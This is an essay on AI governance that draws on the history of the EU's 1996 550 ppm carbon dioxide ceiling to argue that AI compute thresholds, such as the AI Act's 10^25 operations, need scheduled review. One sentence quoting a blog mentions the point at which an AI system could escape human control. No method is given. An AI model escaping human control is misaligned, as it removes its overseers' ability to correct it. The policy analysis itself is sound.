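# Should AI safety thresholds be reviewed on a schedule? Lessons from the 550 ppm climate ceiling

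## What is a safety threshold, and why can it go out of date?

A safety threshold is a number on a measurable scale at which a limit or duty applies, meant to keep some harm within bounds. Examples include speed limits and legal limits on lead in drinking water. Governments and companies now set such thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. People choose a threshold using what they know at the time, so it can go out of date if knowledge improves or the world changes and nobody updates it. One remedy is scheduled review, a duty to re-examine a threshold by a set date whether or not anything has prompted it. Climate policy is a useful case for judging whether AI thresholds need scheduled review, because one of its best-known numbers turned out to be wrong within a decade.

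That number was 550 parts per million (ppm) by volume, which means that a million litres of air contain 550 litres of carbon dioxide. In June 1996 the environment ministers of the European Union declared that the Earth's average temperature should rise no more than 2 °C above its pre-industrial level. They concluded that carbon dioxide concentrations below 550 ppm "should guide global limitation and reduction efforts" (quoted in Hare, 2008). According to Carbon Brief's *Two degrees*, a history of the limit, the ministers were the first political body to back 2 °C formally. Less than nine years later, in *Winning the Battle Against Global Climate Change* (2005), the European Commission reported that at 550 ppm the chance of staying within 2 °C was one in six or less.

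The two statements use slightly different units. The ministers counted only carbon dioxide. The Commission used CO2-equivalent, the concentration of carbon dioxide that would by itself cause as much warming as all the greenhouse gases counted. AirClim's *High Noon for 2°C* lists the other gases as methane, nitrous oxide and various fluorocarbons. An atmosphere with 550 ppm of carbon dioxide plus these other gases causes more warming than one with 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent, so the odds for the ministers' number were worse than one in six.

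The nearest counterpart in AI is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Developers train an AI model by exposing it to data and adjusting its internal numbers, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes, often given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one A100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed, so a training run of 10^25 operations would take one chip about a thousand years. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report on models above 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would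 cost roughly $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, used rounder figures of $10 million and $100 million, and predicted that the European threshold would cover more companies than its drafters expected.

### Harm, proxy and relation

The limits on carbon dioxide and computation both use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for a harm. A threshold of this kind always has three parts: the harm to avoid, the proxy, and an estimate of how the harm grows as the proxy grows.

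In the climate case, the harm is the damage from warming beyond 2 °C, and the proxy is the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide. The estimate depends mainly on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after that concentration doubles. Since 550 ppm is about twice the pre-industrial concentration, the ceiling limits warming to 2 °C only if climate sensitivity is about 2 °C or less.

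For AI, the harm might be an epidemic that a model helped somebody to start, or an attack on a power grid, and the proxy is the operation count. The proxy and the harm are connected by more links than in the climate case, and the links are weaker. Heim and Koessler write that training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error in predicting data), loss correlates with what the model can do, and what it can do correlates with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", though they defend its use in law. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which surveyed 166 experts in late 2024, found that they broadly agreed there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, but disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play.

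The main reason to accept an imperfect proxy is that it is available early. The climate system responds with a lag, so by the time warming reaches 2 °C, gas already in the air has committed the planet to more. Likewise, a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases its case for compute limits on this point. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It would prefer to limit abilities directly, but fears that a test after training could come too late.

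Drafters in both fields could have chosen other proxies. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, noted that governments could limit concentration, temperature, sea level or ocean acidity, and treated these as quite different criteria. For AI, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, discusses compute alongside two alternatives. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of the harm itself, much as aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure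 per flight hour. AI has very little of the failure data that supports such a figure in aviation. Measures closer to the harm are harder to take, and most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise.

### Ceilings and triggers

The 550 ppm figure was a ceiling, a threshold that is not to be exceeded. It placed no duty on any particular power station, but the policy would have failed if the atmosphere had gone past it and stayed there. The 10^25 figure in the AI Act is a trigger. A developer may exceed it, but must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the number of operations used to train it. Heim and Koessler call this use of compute an "initial filter" and point to similar filters in other areas of regulation.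 The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, checks whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment.

This difference limits how much the climate case can prove. If a ceiling is too high, everyone can comply with it and the harm still happens. A trigger that is too high may let a dangerous model go unexamined, though its developer or an outside tester may still catch the danger some other way. A trigger that is too low creates paperwork and takes up regulators' time, which is annoying but easy to undo. There is also only one atmosphere, so a single reading shows whether the world has kept to the ceiling, whereas a compute threshold applies to each model separately and any number of models can cross it.

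Compute thresholds can be ceilings too. MIRI's proposed agreement uses compute for both kinds of threshold. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires runs between 10^22 and 10^24 to be declared, approved in advance and monitored. Capability thresholds can also be either kind, depending on whether crossing one obliges the developer to add safeguards or to stop.

### Three reasons a threshold goes out of date

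*The estimate of the relation improves.* This happened to 550 ppm. Carbon dioxide trapped heat in 2005 just as it had in 1996, but by then scientists could put probabilities on the warming that a given concentration would cause. In a presentation on 2 February 2005, Meinshausen (2005), a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, put the risk of passing 2 °C at 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent between 70 and 99 per cent. The Commission accepted this a week later and recommended a strategy that would leave room to move to a lower concentration if new science justified it. Better estimates can also loosen a threshold. Heim and Koessler observe that regulators chose their compute thresholds because large models *might* be dangerous, and they expect such thresholds to rise as understanding improves.

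*The relation itself changes.* Here the old estimate may have been right at the time. The clearest example is improving algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. MIRI cites an estimate that this compute falls about threefold each year, and adds that more recent data suggest a faster fall. At the threefold rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations takes about 10^24 two years later, so a model that has it can fall well below the European threshold. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite gains from such work equal to between 5 and 20 times as much training compute. The damage a given ability can do also changes. It falls as society learns to defend itself, and rises as attackers become more numerous or more willing to use AI.

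*Society accepts a different level of risk.* A threshold can become obsolete in this way without any new scientific findings. By Meinshausen's figures, stabilising below 400 ppm of CO2-equivalent would make it "likely" that warming stayed within 2 °C, whereas 550 ppm made it unlikely. The right number depends on how much risk people will accept, which climate models can't determine. The IPCC observed in 2007 that differing judgments about acceptable risk affect the level that policy aims for. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of the United Nations climate convention's stated aim, reported that specific examples of dangerous change pointed to limits anywhere from 1 to 4 °C, and from 450 to 700 ppm of CO2-equivalent.

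A safety threshold can go out of date partly because harm usually grows smoothly and somebody has to choose where to draw the line. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay on the AI blog Second Thoughts, calls temperature targets rallying cries and expects any number for AI to be just as arbitrary. It allows one exception, the point at which an AI system could escape human control, which may be a real threshold, though nobody knows where it is. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner's essay, recalls that many people forgot that 1.5 °C, a stricter goal that governments added later, was a convention and came to think of it as a cliff. When 2024 became the first full year above it, the movement had to explain in a hurry that all was not lost. The campaigner still thinks such numbers were useful because they focused attention and gave advocates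 something to hold governments to. But since people choose where to set a threshold, a change in what they will tolerate is a legitimate reason to move it.

### Two senses of "models improve"

The word "model" means different things in climate science and AI regulation. A climate model is an instrument, and improving it helps scientists predict the same physics more accurately without changing the atmosphere. An AI model is the thing being regulated, so improving it changes the source of the possible harm. The safe concentration fell as climate models improved, but that doesn't show that AI thresholds should fall as AI models improve.

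A better test for dangerous abilities, or a better estimate of how those abilities grow with compute, is the AI equivalent of a better climate model. But AI models themselves also improve, and climate has no equivalent of that. It would be something like carbon dioxide whose warming power tripled every year.

The 550 ppm ceiling went out of date almost entirely because estimates improved. Such revisions may eventually settle down, since the estimates are closing in on a fixed fact about the climate. Estimates behind compute thresholds will improve too, but what a given amount of compute can do also changes as algorithms improve, so even a regulator who got the number exactly right would have to review it again. The climate case therefore, if anything, understates how often an AI threshold will need review. It is a much weaker guide to whether the threshold should rise or fall.

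### Earlier comparisons between climate and AI

Several writers have applied ideas from climate policy to AI. Wiener and Rowell (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, look to climate policy for lessons about AI that is as capable as people in every area. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* draws on two decades of change in the American energy sector. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries* (2026) proposes thresholds for AI and related technologies, modelled on "planetary boundaries", limits that environmental scientists have suggested for the Earth as a whole.

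The closest precedent is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), which proposes an AI governance equivalent of the 2 °C target. It would cap the largest training run at a level that rises by 58 per cent a year, from 10^24 operations in 2022 to 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. The proposal also adjusts for changes in how much compute a given result requires. If a new algorithm cuts that amount by some factor, the operations counted for any model that uses it are multiplied by the same factor.

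Nobody appears to have compared the 550 ppm ceiling with AI thresholds before, so critics have not yet tested the comparison. Nardo used the temperature limit instead, and the choice matters because the two halves of the ministers' 1996 declaration fared differently. Governments kept the temperature limit and tightened it in the Paris Agreement of 2015, while the concentration ceiling failed. Training compute is more like the concentration, since both are a step further removed from the harm than temperature is.

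## How was the 550 ppm ceiling set, and why was it later judged too high?

The 2 °C limit and the 550 ppm ceiling come from a meeting of the European Union's environment ministers in Luxembourg on 25 June 1996. The ministers had to settle the EU's position for a United Nations climate conference in Geneva the next month, on a crowded agenda that also included biocides, zoos and genetically modified maize. John Gummer, who represented Britain, told Parliament that they had agreed conclusions on that position (Hansard, 1996). The newspaper European Voice (1996) gave the climate statement a few lines, which mentioned neither 2 °C nor 550 ppm. It reported the ministers' view that stabilising carbon dioxide would eventually require emissions below half their level at the time, and said that hours of talks had ended without targets for cutting them.

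By pairing the 550 ppm ceiling with the 2 °C limit, the ministers treated a doubling of carbon dioxide as causing about 2 °C of warming. The IPCC's best estimate at the time was 2.5 °C. The ceiling was therefore too high for the limit when the ministers adopted it, so better science can't be the whole reason it was later lowered.

### The origin of the 2 °C limit

The temperature limit has a longer and vaguer history than the ceiling. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011) found no clear origin for it in *2°C*, a working paper for the French policy institute IDDRI. People have discussed 2 °C of global warming in so many settings since the 1970s that nobody can now say who first proposed the limit. The paper suggests that the focus on a single global temperature grew out of work on climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Scientists have studied that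 question since the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius.

One early argument for a limit came in the late 1970s, when some researchers tried to define a safe climate by the range within which temperatures had varied naturally. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues write in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2015) that warming of more than 2 °C would take the Earth outside its temperature range for the past several million years. They think the comparison makes sense for ecosystems but is harder to apply to people, who have much better technology than their ancestors and also have to support a population of more than seven billion.

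Knutti and colleagues trace 2 °C as a policy goal to the early 1990s. The European Commission later wrote that the ministers had acted in 1996 "on the basis of" the IPCC's second assessment report. But the IPCC had not recommended 2 °C, and its mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy. Cointe and colleagues point out that the IPCC cites the limit as a European Union proposal. Yet governments credited the limit to scientists in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, which recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2 °C.

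### From a temperature to a concentration

To turn a temperature limit into a concentration, climate scientists use a short formula. What matters for warming is the ratio by which carbon dioxide has grown, so going from 278 to 556 ppm traps as much extra heat as going from 556 to 1,112 ppm. Meinshausen gives the extra heat as 5.35 × ln(C/278) watts per square metre, in his chapter of *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change*, edited by Schellnhuber, Cramer and colleagues (2006). C is the concentration in ppm, and 278 is its pre-industrial value. A doubling therefore adds about 3.7 watts. With S for climate sensitivity, the warming that those 3.7 watts eventually cause, this gives:

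eventual warming = S × log2(C / 278)

The base-2 logarithm counts doublings of the concentration. If S is 3 °C, one doubling eventually warms the Earth by 3 °C and two doublings by 6 °C. The background note *<2°C Trajectories* (Meinshausen, 2006) uses this example. Solving the formula for C gives the concentration that meets a given warming limit: C = 278 × 2^(limit/S).

In its reports of 1990, 1996 and 2001 the IPCC put S between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Across that range the formula gives these results:

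| Climate sensitivity (°C) | Eventual warming at 550 ppm (°C) | Concentration that gives 2 °C (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 701 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 556 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 484 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 441 |
| 4.5 | 4.4 | 378 |

The last column covers a wide range. The IPCC gives the 2005 concentration of carbon dioxide as 379 ppm. If sensitivity were 4.5 °C, that would already have been enough for 2 °C of warming. If sensitivity were 1.5 °C, the concentration could nearly double from its 2005 level before reaching that point.

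### Why 550?

With the IPCC's best estimate of 2.5 °C, a ceiling meant to hold warming to 2 °C should have been about 484 ppm. The drafters could have reached 550 in a few ways.

The ministers may have been thinking of the year 2100. The formula gives eventual warming, but the oceans take centuries to catch up, so the temperature in 2100 would still be below its final level. The IPCC often gave its findings at the time as warming by 2100. Summarising them in 1996, the European Environment Agency reported warming of about 2 °C by 2100 for mid-range emissions and the best estimate of climate sensitivity. It also quoted a projection in which carbon dioxide reached almost twice its pre-industrial level by the end of the century. Someone reading the two findings together could easily have concluded that a doubling meant 2 °C. But they were separate projections, and the 2 °C was measured from 1990.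 The IPCC later treated 2 °C above pre-industrial as equal to 1.4 °C above 1990, so the projection was for about 2.6 °C when measured from the ministers' pre-industrial baseline.

The time lag also strengthens the case for 550 ppm only slightly. Meinshausen found that, on a path that levels off at 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent, the chance of staying below 2 °C until 2100 was only a little higher than the chance of staying below it permanently.

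Or the drafters may have assumed a sensitivity of 2 °C, which lay inside the IPCC's range. Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and eleven colleagues wrote in the book edited by Schellnhuber and colleagues that many policy studies still assumed 2 to 2.5 °C for illustration. By then the evidence made such a low value look unlikely, and they called basing policy on 2 °C "a considerable gamble".

The 550 ppm figure most likely came from doubling the pre-industrial concentration of 278 ppm, which gives 556, or roughly 550. A doubling was a convenient reference point because scientists define climate sensitivity as the warming it causes, and so have studied its effects most. Negotiators were using it too. According to the *Report of the Third Session of the Ad Hoc Group* (1996), one speaker at United Nations climate talks in March 1996, three months before the Luxembourg meeting, argued from stabilisation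 at double the pre-industrial concentration.

These explanations are compatible, and the most plausible account is that the drafters took the number from the doubling of CO2, then thought it consistent with 2 °C because they assumed a low climate sensitivity or looked no further than 2100. This is an inference from ideas circulating at the time, and the drafters' actual reasoning remains uncertain.

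The ministers did ask for concentrations below 550 ppm, and 484 ppm meets that request. But a ceiling is useful because people can plan up to it, and this one left no margin for error. Anyone who planned up to 550 ppm was relying on a climate sensitivity of 2.03 °C or less, when the IPCC's range extended to 4.5 °C.

### The revision of 2004 and 2005

The ministers had backed away from 550 ppm by the end of 2004. Meinshausen quotes the conclusions of two of their meetings. In Luxembourg in October, they reaffirmed 2 °C as a long-term objective, while recognising that even this much warming would have significant effects on ecosystems and water resources. In Brussels on 20 December, they recognised that stabilising above 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent was unlikely to be consistent with 2 °C. They also recognised that "a reasonable chance" of meeting the limit might require a level "well below" 550,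 but they did not propose a new number.

Six weeks later, on 1–3 February 2005, about 200 people from some 30 countries met at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, in Exeter. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had called the conference as Britain began its year chairing the G8 group of large economies. He wanted to know what level of greenhouse gases was "self-evidently too much". The conference book's editors replied that science alone couldn't identify a single level, because the choice also required value judgments. Scientists could, however, estimate how likely each level was to keep warming within a given limit, and Meinshausen's talk did this for 2 °C.

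He collected published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, which are curves showing how likely each value is. For each concentration, he then used the formula to find the sensitivity that would produce exactly 2 °C of warming. At 550 ppm that sensitivity is 2.03 °C, so the risk of passing 2 °C is the probability that the true sensitivity is higher, which can be read off each curve.

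The talk's range of 70 to 99 per cent reflects the differences between the curves. His peer-reviewed 2006 chapter uses eleven of them and gives a slightly wider range of 63 to 99 per cent. Even on the most favourable curve, 550 ppm was still more likely than not to fail. The table below gives his published risks alongside the critical sensitivity calculated from the formula.

| CO2-equivalent (ppm) | Sensitivity above which warming passes 2 °C | Lowest risk | Mean risk | Highest risk |
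|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 6.0 °C | 0% | 7% | 31% |
| 400 | 3.8 °C | 8% | 28% | 57% |
| 450 | 2.9 °C | 26% | 54% | 78% |
| 475 | 2.6 °C | 38% | 64% | 90% |
| 550 | 2.0 °C | 63% | 82% | 99% |
| 650 | 1.6 °C | 82% | 92% | 100% |

Meinshausen called success "likely" at around 400 ppm, using the IPCC's term for a probability of at least 66 per cent. Seven of the eleven curves met that threshold at this concentration.

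The Commission gave 550 ppm a chance of "at most one in six" of keeping warming below 2 °C. This matches one of Meinshausen's slides, which shows a mean chance of about 16 per cent. If the slide was the source, the Commission reported an average as a maximum. The most favourable curve in the talk showed a 30 per cent chance. The error, if it was one, made the case against 550 ppm look slightly more certain than it was, though every curve put the chance below 50 per cent.

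Meinshausen also used MAGICC, a simple model of the Earth's energy balance and the slow mixing of heat into the ocean, to see how warming would unfold over time. The odds in the table don't depend on this model. For each value of sensitivity, he tried 961 combinations of ocean mixing and cooling by sulphate particles, and kept the one that best matched past observations. Using the IPCC's traditional range for sensitivity, he found that the path to 550 ppm led to warming of between 1.4 and 2.9 °C by 2100. When he also required the model to fit measurements of heat in the ocean, the upper figure rose to 3.6 °C.

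The model runs also led Meinshausen to conclude that policy should focus on the peak concentration rather than the level at which the atmosphere finally settles. By 2005 the world could hardly stop at 400 ppm, so his lowest path rises to 475 ppm and returns to 400 around 2150. The temporary excess cut the chance of staying below 2 °C by 5 to 35 percentage points, compared with a steady 400 ppm. In his 2006 note, he compared the climate to an oven. If someone turns the dial up to 220 °C and back down quickly enough, the oven never gets that hot.

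Not everyone drew a 400 ppm limit from the Exeter conference. *The Climate Change Challenge* (2005), a European Community paper that Britain presented at a seminar of government experts in May 2005, concluded from the conference that greenhouse gases would probably have to stay below about 450 ppm of CO2-equivalent. By Meinshausen's figures, that level gives slightly worse than even odds of staying below 2 °C. In 2007 the IPCC came closer to his reading, reporting that cutting the risk of passing 2 °C below 33 per cent would require less than 410 ppm on most of the published curves, though individual curves ranged from 350 to 470 ppm.

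### What moved the number

Between 1996 and 2005, the ceiling fell from 550 ppm to about 410. Several changes contributed to that fall, and the formula can be used to separate their effects.

The unit changed from carbon dioxide to CO2-equivalent, so the fall was larger than it looks. Meinshausen's path to 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent contains only about 475 ppm of carbon dioxide. If the ministers' 550 ppm of carbon dioxide came with other gases in the same proportion, the total would be about 640 ppm of CO2-equivalent. The European Commission put the odds of limiting warming to 2°C at one in sixteen for 650 ppm, which is close to what the ministers had allowed.

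This difference was easy to overlook because the two measures were nearly equal at the time. The IPCC puts the atmosphere of 2005 at 379 ppm of carbon dioxide and 375 ppm of CO2-equivalent. The second figure includes the cooling effect of aerosols, fine particles in the air, many of which come from burning coal and oil. In 2005 that cooling roughly cancelled the warming from methane and the other gases. Meinshausen's paths assume that sulphur pollution falls steeply, and as the air gets cleaner and this cooling weakens, the two measures diverge.

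The next change was to replace a single value of sensitivity with a probability distribution. Much of this was a new way of using old science. In 2001, the climate scientists Wigley and Raper had turned the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C into a probability curve, which became one of the eleven that Meinshausen used. A curve of the same type (lognormal, with a longer tail on the high side) that has 90 per cent of its probability inside the IPCC's range gives a 77 per cent risk of passing 2 °C at 550 ppm. It also gives a 9 per cent risk of passing 4 °C, the same figure Meinshausen reports for Wigley and Raper's curve. Across all eleven curves, the mean risk of passing 2 °C was 82 per cent. Fifteen years of research on sensitivity had therefore raised the estimated risk by about five percentage points from what the IPCC's 1990 range already implied.

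The last change was that people wanted better odds of success. A ceiling based on a single best estimate gives roughly an even chance of success, since the true value may be higher or lower than the estimate. By 2005 Meinshausen and others were asking what it would take to make success likely. Each row of the next table changes one assumption from the row above.

| Basis for the ceiling | CO2-equivalent (ppm) |
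|---|---|
| The ministers' 550 ppm of carbon dioxide, plus other gases | about 640 |
| 550 ppm with all gases counted (assumes a sensitivity of about 2 °C) | 550 |
| The IPCC's best estimate of 1995, a sensitivity of 2.5 °C | 484 |
| The IPCC's range of 1990 as a curve, with an even chance of success | 474 |
| The same curve, with a two-in-three chance | 441 |
| Most of the curves published by 2005, with a two-in-three chance | about 410 |

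Only the last step, about 30 ppm of the 230 ppm fall, depends on estimates of climate sensitivity that nobody had in 1996. The other 200 ppm or so came from counting all the gases, using the IPCC's own best estimate, and requiring better odds. Taking the steps in a different order changes the other rows of the table but hardly changes the 30 ppm.

The climate science blog RealClimate also saw the Exeter conference as a continuation of earlier work, remarking that its steering committee had made it very clear that it was building on the IPCC's 2001 report.

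By 2005, new research had added much more to what was known about the risk of extreme warming at 550 ppm than about whether that level was compatible with 2 °C. On Wigley and Raper's curve, the risk of passing 4 °C was 9 per cent. On a curve that James Murphy and colleagues at the Met Office published in 2004, it was 25 per cent, and seven of the eleven curves put it between 10 and 33 per cent.

A competent review in 1997 could have lowered the ceiling to about 440 ppm using existing evidence and a pocket calculator, provided that the reviewers asked how likely the ceiling was to work. A rule that called for review only when new evidence appeared might well have missed the problem, which is one reason to schedule reviews in advance.

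### Why sensitivity stayed uncertain, and where it stands now

Scientists can't measure climate sensitivity directly, because they can't double the carbon dioxide in the air, hold it there and wait for the oceans to finish warming. They can more easily observe feedbacks, the changes in the Earth's energy balance as its surface warms. For each degree of warming, the planet loses a certain number of extra watts per square metre to space. The sensitivity is the 3.7 watts per square metre added by a doubling of carbon dioxide, divided by that number.

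The division makes high values hard to rule out. Suppose the planet sheds 1.24 watts per degree, which makes sensitivity 3 °C. If the true figure is half a watt higher, sensitivity is 2.1 °C, almost a degree lower. If it is half a watt lower, sensitivity is 5 °C, two degrees higher. Allen and colleagues add that the data constrain the high end so weakly that estimates there depend on researchers' starting assumptions. Meinshausen accepted that these assumptions were somewhat arbitrary. He used the curves as published, apart from cutting some off at 10 °C, so that the spread between them would reflect the disagreement.

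Allen and colleagues, in the book edited by Schellnhuber and colleagues, conclude that a policy makes better use of the evidence if it fixes the temperature and leaves the concentration open than if it does the reverse. The concentration that meets a given temperature limit depends on feedbacks, which scientists can observe fairly well, while the warming from a given concentration depends on sensitivity, which they can't observe as well. The EU took roughly this approach in December 2004, when it kept the 2 °C limit and dropped the 550 ppm ceiling. The argument supports keeping the statement of the harm and treating the proxy as provisional.

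Estimates of sensitivity narrowed slowly after that. In 2015, Knutti and colleagues still gave the likely range as 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same as in 1990. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report narrowed the likely range substantially in 2021, putting it at 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

Under the likely range for climate sensitivity published in 2021, 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent eventually leads to warming of between 2.5 and 3.9 °C, and a ceiling for 2 °C falls between 393 and 484 ppm. A 550 ppm ceiling would limit warming to 2 °C only if sensitivity were at or below the bottom of the very likely range, which has about a one in twenty chance. The later science therefore strengthened the case for abandoning 550 ppm, but it came sixteen years after the 2005 decision to do so.

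### The objection that 2 °C was political anyway

All these calculations take the temperature limit as given. Knutti and colleagues argue that no scientific assessment has ever justified 2 °C as a safe level, and that it is a compromise between what governments thought desirable and what they thought possible. They compare choosing any such target to agreeing on one speed limit for every road. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, similarly told the Exeter conference that society should decide what counts as dangerous, using inputs from science.

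If that's right, one might say that 550 ppm was never too high. If the ministers had chosen a limit of 2.5 °C, 550 ppm of CO2-equivalent would have matched the IPCC's 1995 best estimate almost exactly. When the ceiling and the temperature limit proved inconsistent, governments could have kept the ceiling and raised the limit.

The objection is correct about 2 °C, but it doesn't justify the 550 ppm ceiling. The ministers had proposed 550 ppm as a way to stay within 2 °C, and whether it would do so is a question of fact, however they chose the 2 °C limit. Relaxing that limit would also have required some reason to think that warming was less harmful than people had believed in 1996, and most of the evidence at Exeter suggested it was more harmful. For example, Jason Lowe and colleagues modelled the Greenland ice sheet, which would raise sea level by about 7 metres if it melted completely. Even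 with carbon dioxide stabilised at 450 ppm, 5 per cent of their simulations ended in complete and irreversible melting, though over thousands of years.

Choosing how likely the ceiling should be to keep warming within 2 °C is a second value judgment, and it made more difference to the ceiling than the new science did. Meinshausen compares the choice to nuclear safety. Everyone wants to prevent a meltdown, but how many backup generators to install, or whether to build the reactor at all, depends on how sure people want to be. On the curve based on the IPCC's 1990 range, an even chance of staying within 2 °C allows 474 ppm of CO2-equivalent, and a nine-in-ten chance allows 394. That difference of 80 ppm comes only from how much risk people will accept, and it is more than twice the reduction due to newer estimates of sensitivity. In December 2004, the ministers asked for "a reasonable chance"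 without giving a figure.

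## What happened to the climate targets that rested on 550 ppm?

A ceiling on the concentration of carbon dioxide has no effect until governments turn it into limits on emissions. Britain's attempt to do this is the easiest to follow. In June 2000 the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, started from the EU's 550 ppm limit and concluded that Britain should cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 60 per cent by 2050, assuming that other countries made matching efforts. The Commission also advised the government to keep the 550 ppm limit under review, but set no date for a review.

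### From 60 to 80 per cent

In March 2007 the British government put the 60 per cent target into a draft Climate Change Bill, more than two years after EU environment ministers had backed away from 550 ppm. IPPR's *2050 Vision*, a think-tank study from later that year, argued that the science had changed substantially since 2000 and that a cut of at least 80 per cent was now needed. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, promised that a new Committee on Climate Change would revisit the targets as one of its first tasks. In January 2008 Sir Tom Blundell, who had chaired the Royal Commission when it produced the 60 per cent figure, and two other past and present chairs called for at least 80 per cent in an open letter that Green Review (2008) covered.

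The House of Lords still chose to wait for the Committee's advice, and rejected an amendment for 80 per cent by 148 votes to 51. But this time the review had a deadline. According to the government's explanatory notes on *Section 2* of the Act, the Committee had to advise on the level of the target by 1 December 2008. The Committee on Climate Change's *Advice on the long-term (2050) target for reducing UK greenhouse gas emissions* (2008) came in October and recommended a cut of at least 80 per cent. According to a press report archived by an Italian regional government, Regione Valle d'Aosta, the Committee's chairman, Lord Turner, cited research published since 2000, including work on the oceans and forests that absorb carbon dioxide. Ministers accepted the figure within days, and the Act became law on 26 November.

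The Committee on Climate Change derived the 80 per cent target without using a concentration. It later explained in *The IPCC Report and the UK 2050 target* that it had started from a roughly even chance of staying below 2 °C this century, which required global emissions to halve by 2050. Dividing the remaining emissions among the expected population gave about two tonnes per person, 80 per cent less than the average Briton emitted in 1990. The new target also covered six greenhouse gases, while the old one covered only carbon dioxide. The Committee had corrected the choice of unit and the estimate of sensitivity, but it still accepted roughly even odds, and a two-in-three chance would have required a deeper cut.

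### What the Act lets ministers change

The *Climate Change Act 2008* (2008) also set conditions for changing the target again. A minister may alter the percentage only if "significant developments" in climate science, or in European or international law or policy, make it appropriate, or when extending the target to more gases or to international aviation and shipping. The minister must first obtain the Committee's advice, must publish reasons for any departure from it, and needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The same conditions apply to raising or lowering the target, so a government could lower it by pointing to suitable developments.

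For the first amendment, a minister may rely on scientific evidence only if it has emerged since the Act passed, and for each later amendment, only if it is newer than the evidence behind the previous change. This makes it harder for a government to reopen the argument whenever the target becomes expensive. But a similar rule would also have obstructed most of the correction that 550 ppm needed, because little of it depended on new science. A change in how much risk the public will accept is also not a ground for amendment unless it first appears in European or international law or policy.

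### From 80 to 100 per cent

The Committee on Climate Change checked the target twice in the next six years and kept it both times. The first check came in 2010, after a controversy over climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. The Committee's *UK should commit to a 60% cut in emissions by 2030* (2010) found that the controversy had raised concerns about transparency but not about the fundamental science.

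The second followed the IPCC's synthesis report of November 2014. The IPCC found that global emissions cuts of 40 to 70 per cent between 2010 and 2050 were consistent with a likely chance of staying below 2 °C. The Committee's own global path had a cut of 55 to 60 per cent, so an 80 per cent cut for Britain still looked right. If anything, the target looked safer, because the Committee had designed it for even odds and the IPCC's range was for "likely" ones. But the IPCC had also concluded that the world must eventually stop adding carbon dioxide to the air. A 2050 target could be consistent with that finding, but only as an intermediate step.

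The Paris Agreement of 2015 then added an aim of limiting warming to 1.5 °C, and in October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on what that would take. The British government asked the Committee for new advice the same month. In May 2019 the Committee recommended net zero by 2050, meaning that the country would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emitted. Parliament approved the change, which took effect on 27 June. In the UK Government's *Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019* (2019), the minister based the change on developments in scientific knowledge since 2008. A legal account hosted by EUFJE, a forum of European judges, treats the amendment as a response to the Paris Agreement, a ground that would also have satisfied the Act.

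| Decision | What prompted it | Main evidence | Time since the science had moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000: 60% | The Royal Commission's study of energy | The EU's 550 ppm ceiling | About 5 years since the IPCC's best estimate pointed to 484 ppm |
| 2008: at least 80% | A deadline in the Climate Change Bill | The IPCC's 2007 report and later research | Nearly 4 years since EU ministers backed away from 550 ppm |
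| 2014: 80% kept | A new IPCC report | That report | Less than a month |
| 2019: 100% | The Paris Agreement and the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C | The report on 1.5 °C | 8 months since that report, 3½ years since Paris |

The delays shortened once a standing body was responsible for checking the targets. The Royal Commission had asked for a review without setting a date, and no change followed for eight years. A large public campaign also pushed for 80 per cent, so the deadline doesn't fully explain the later change.

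### The international review

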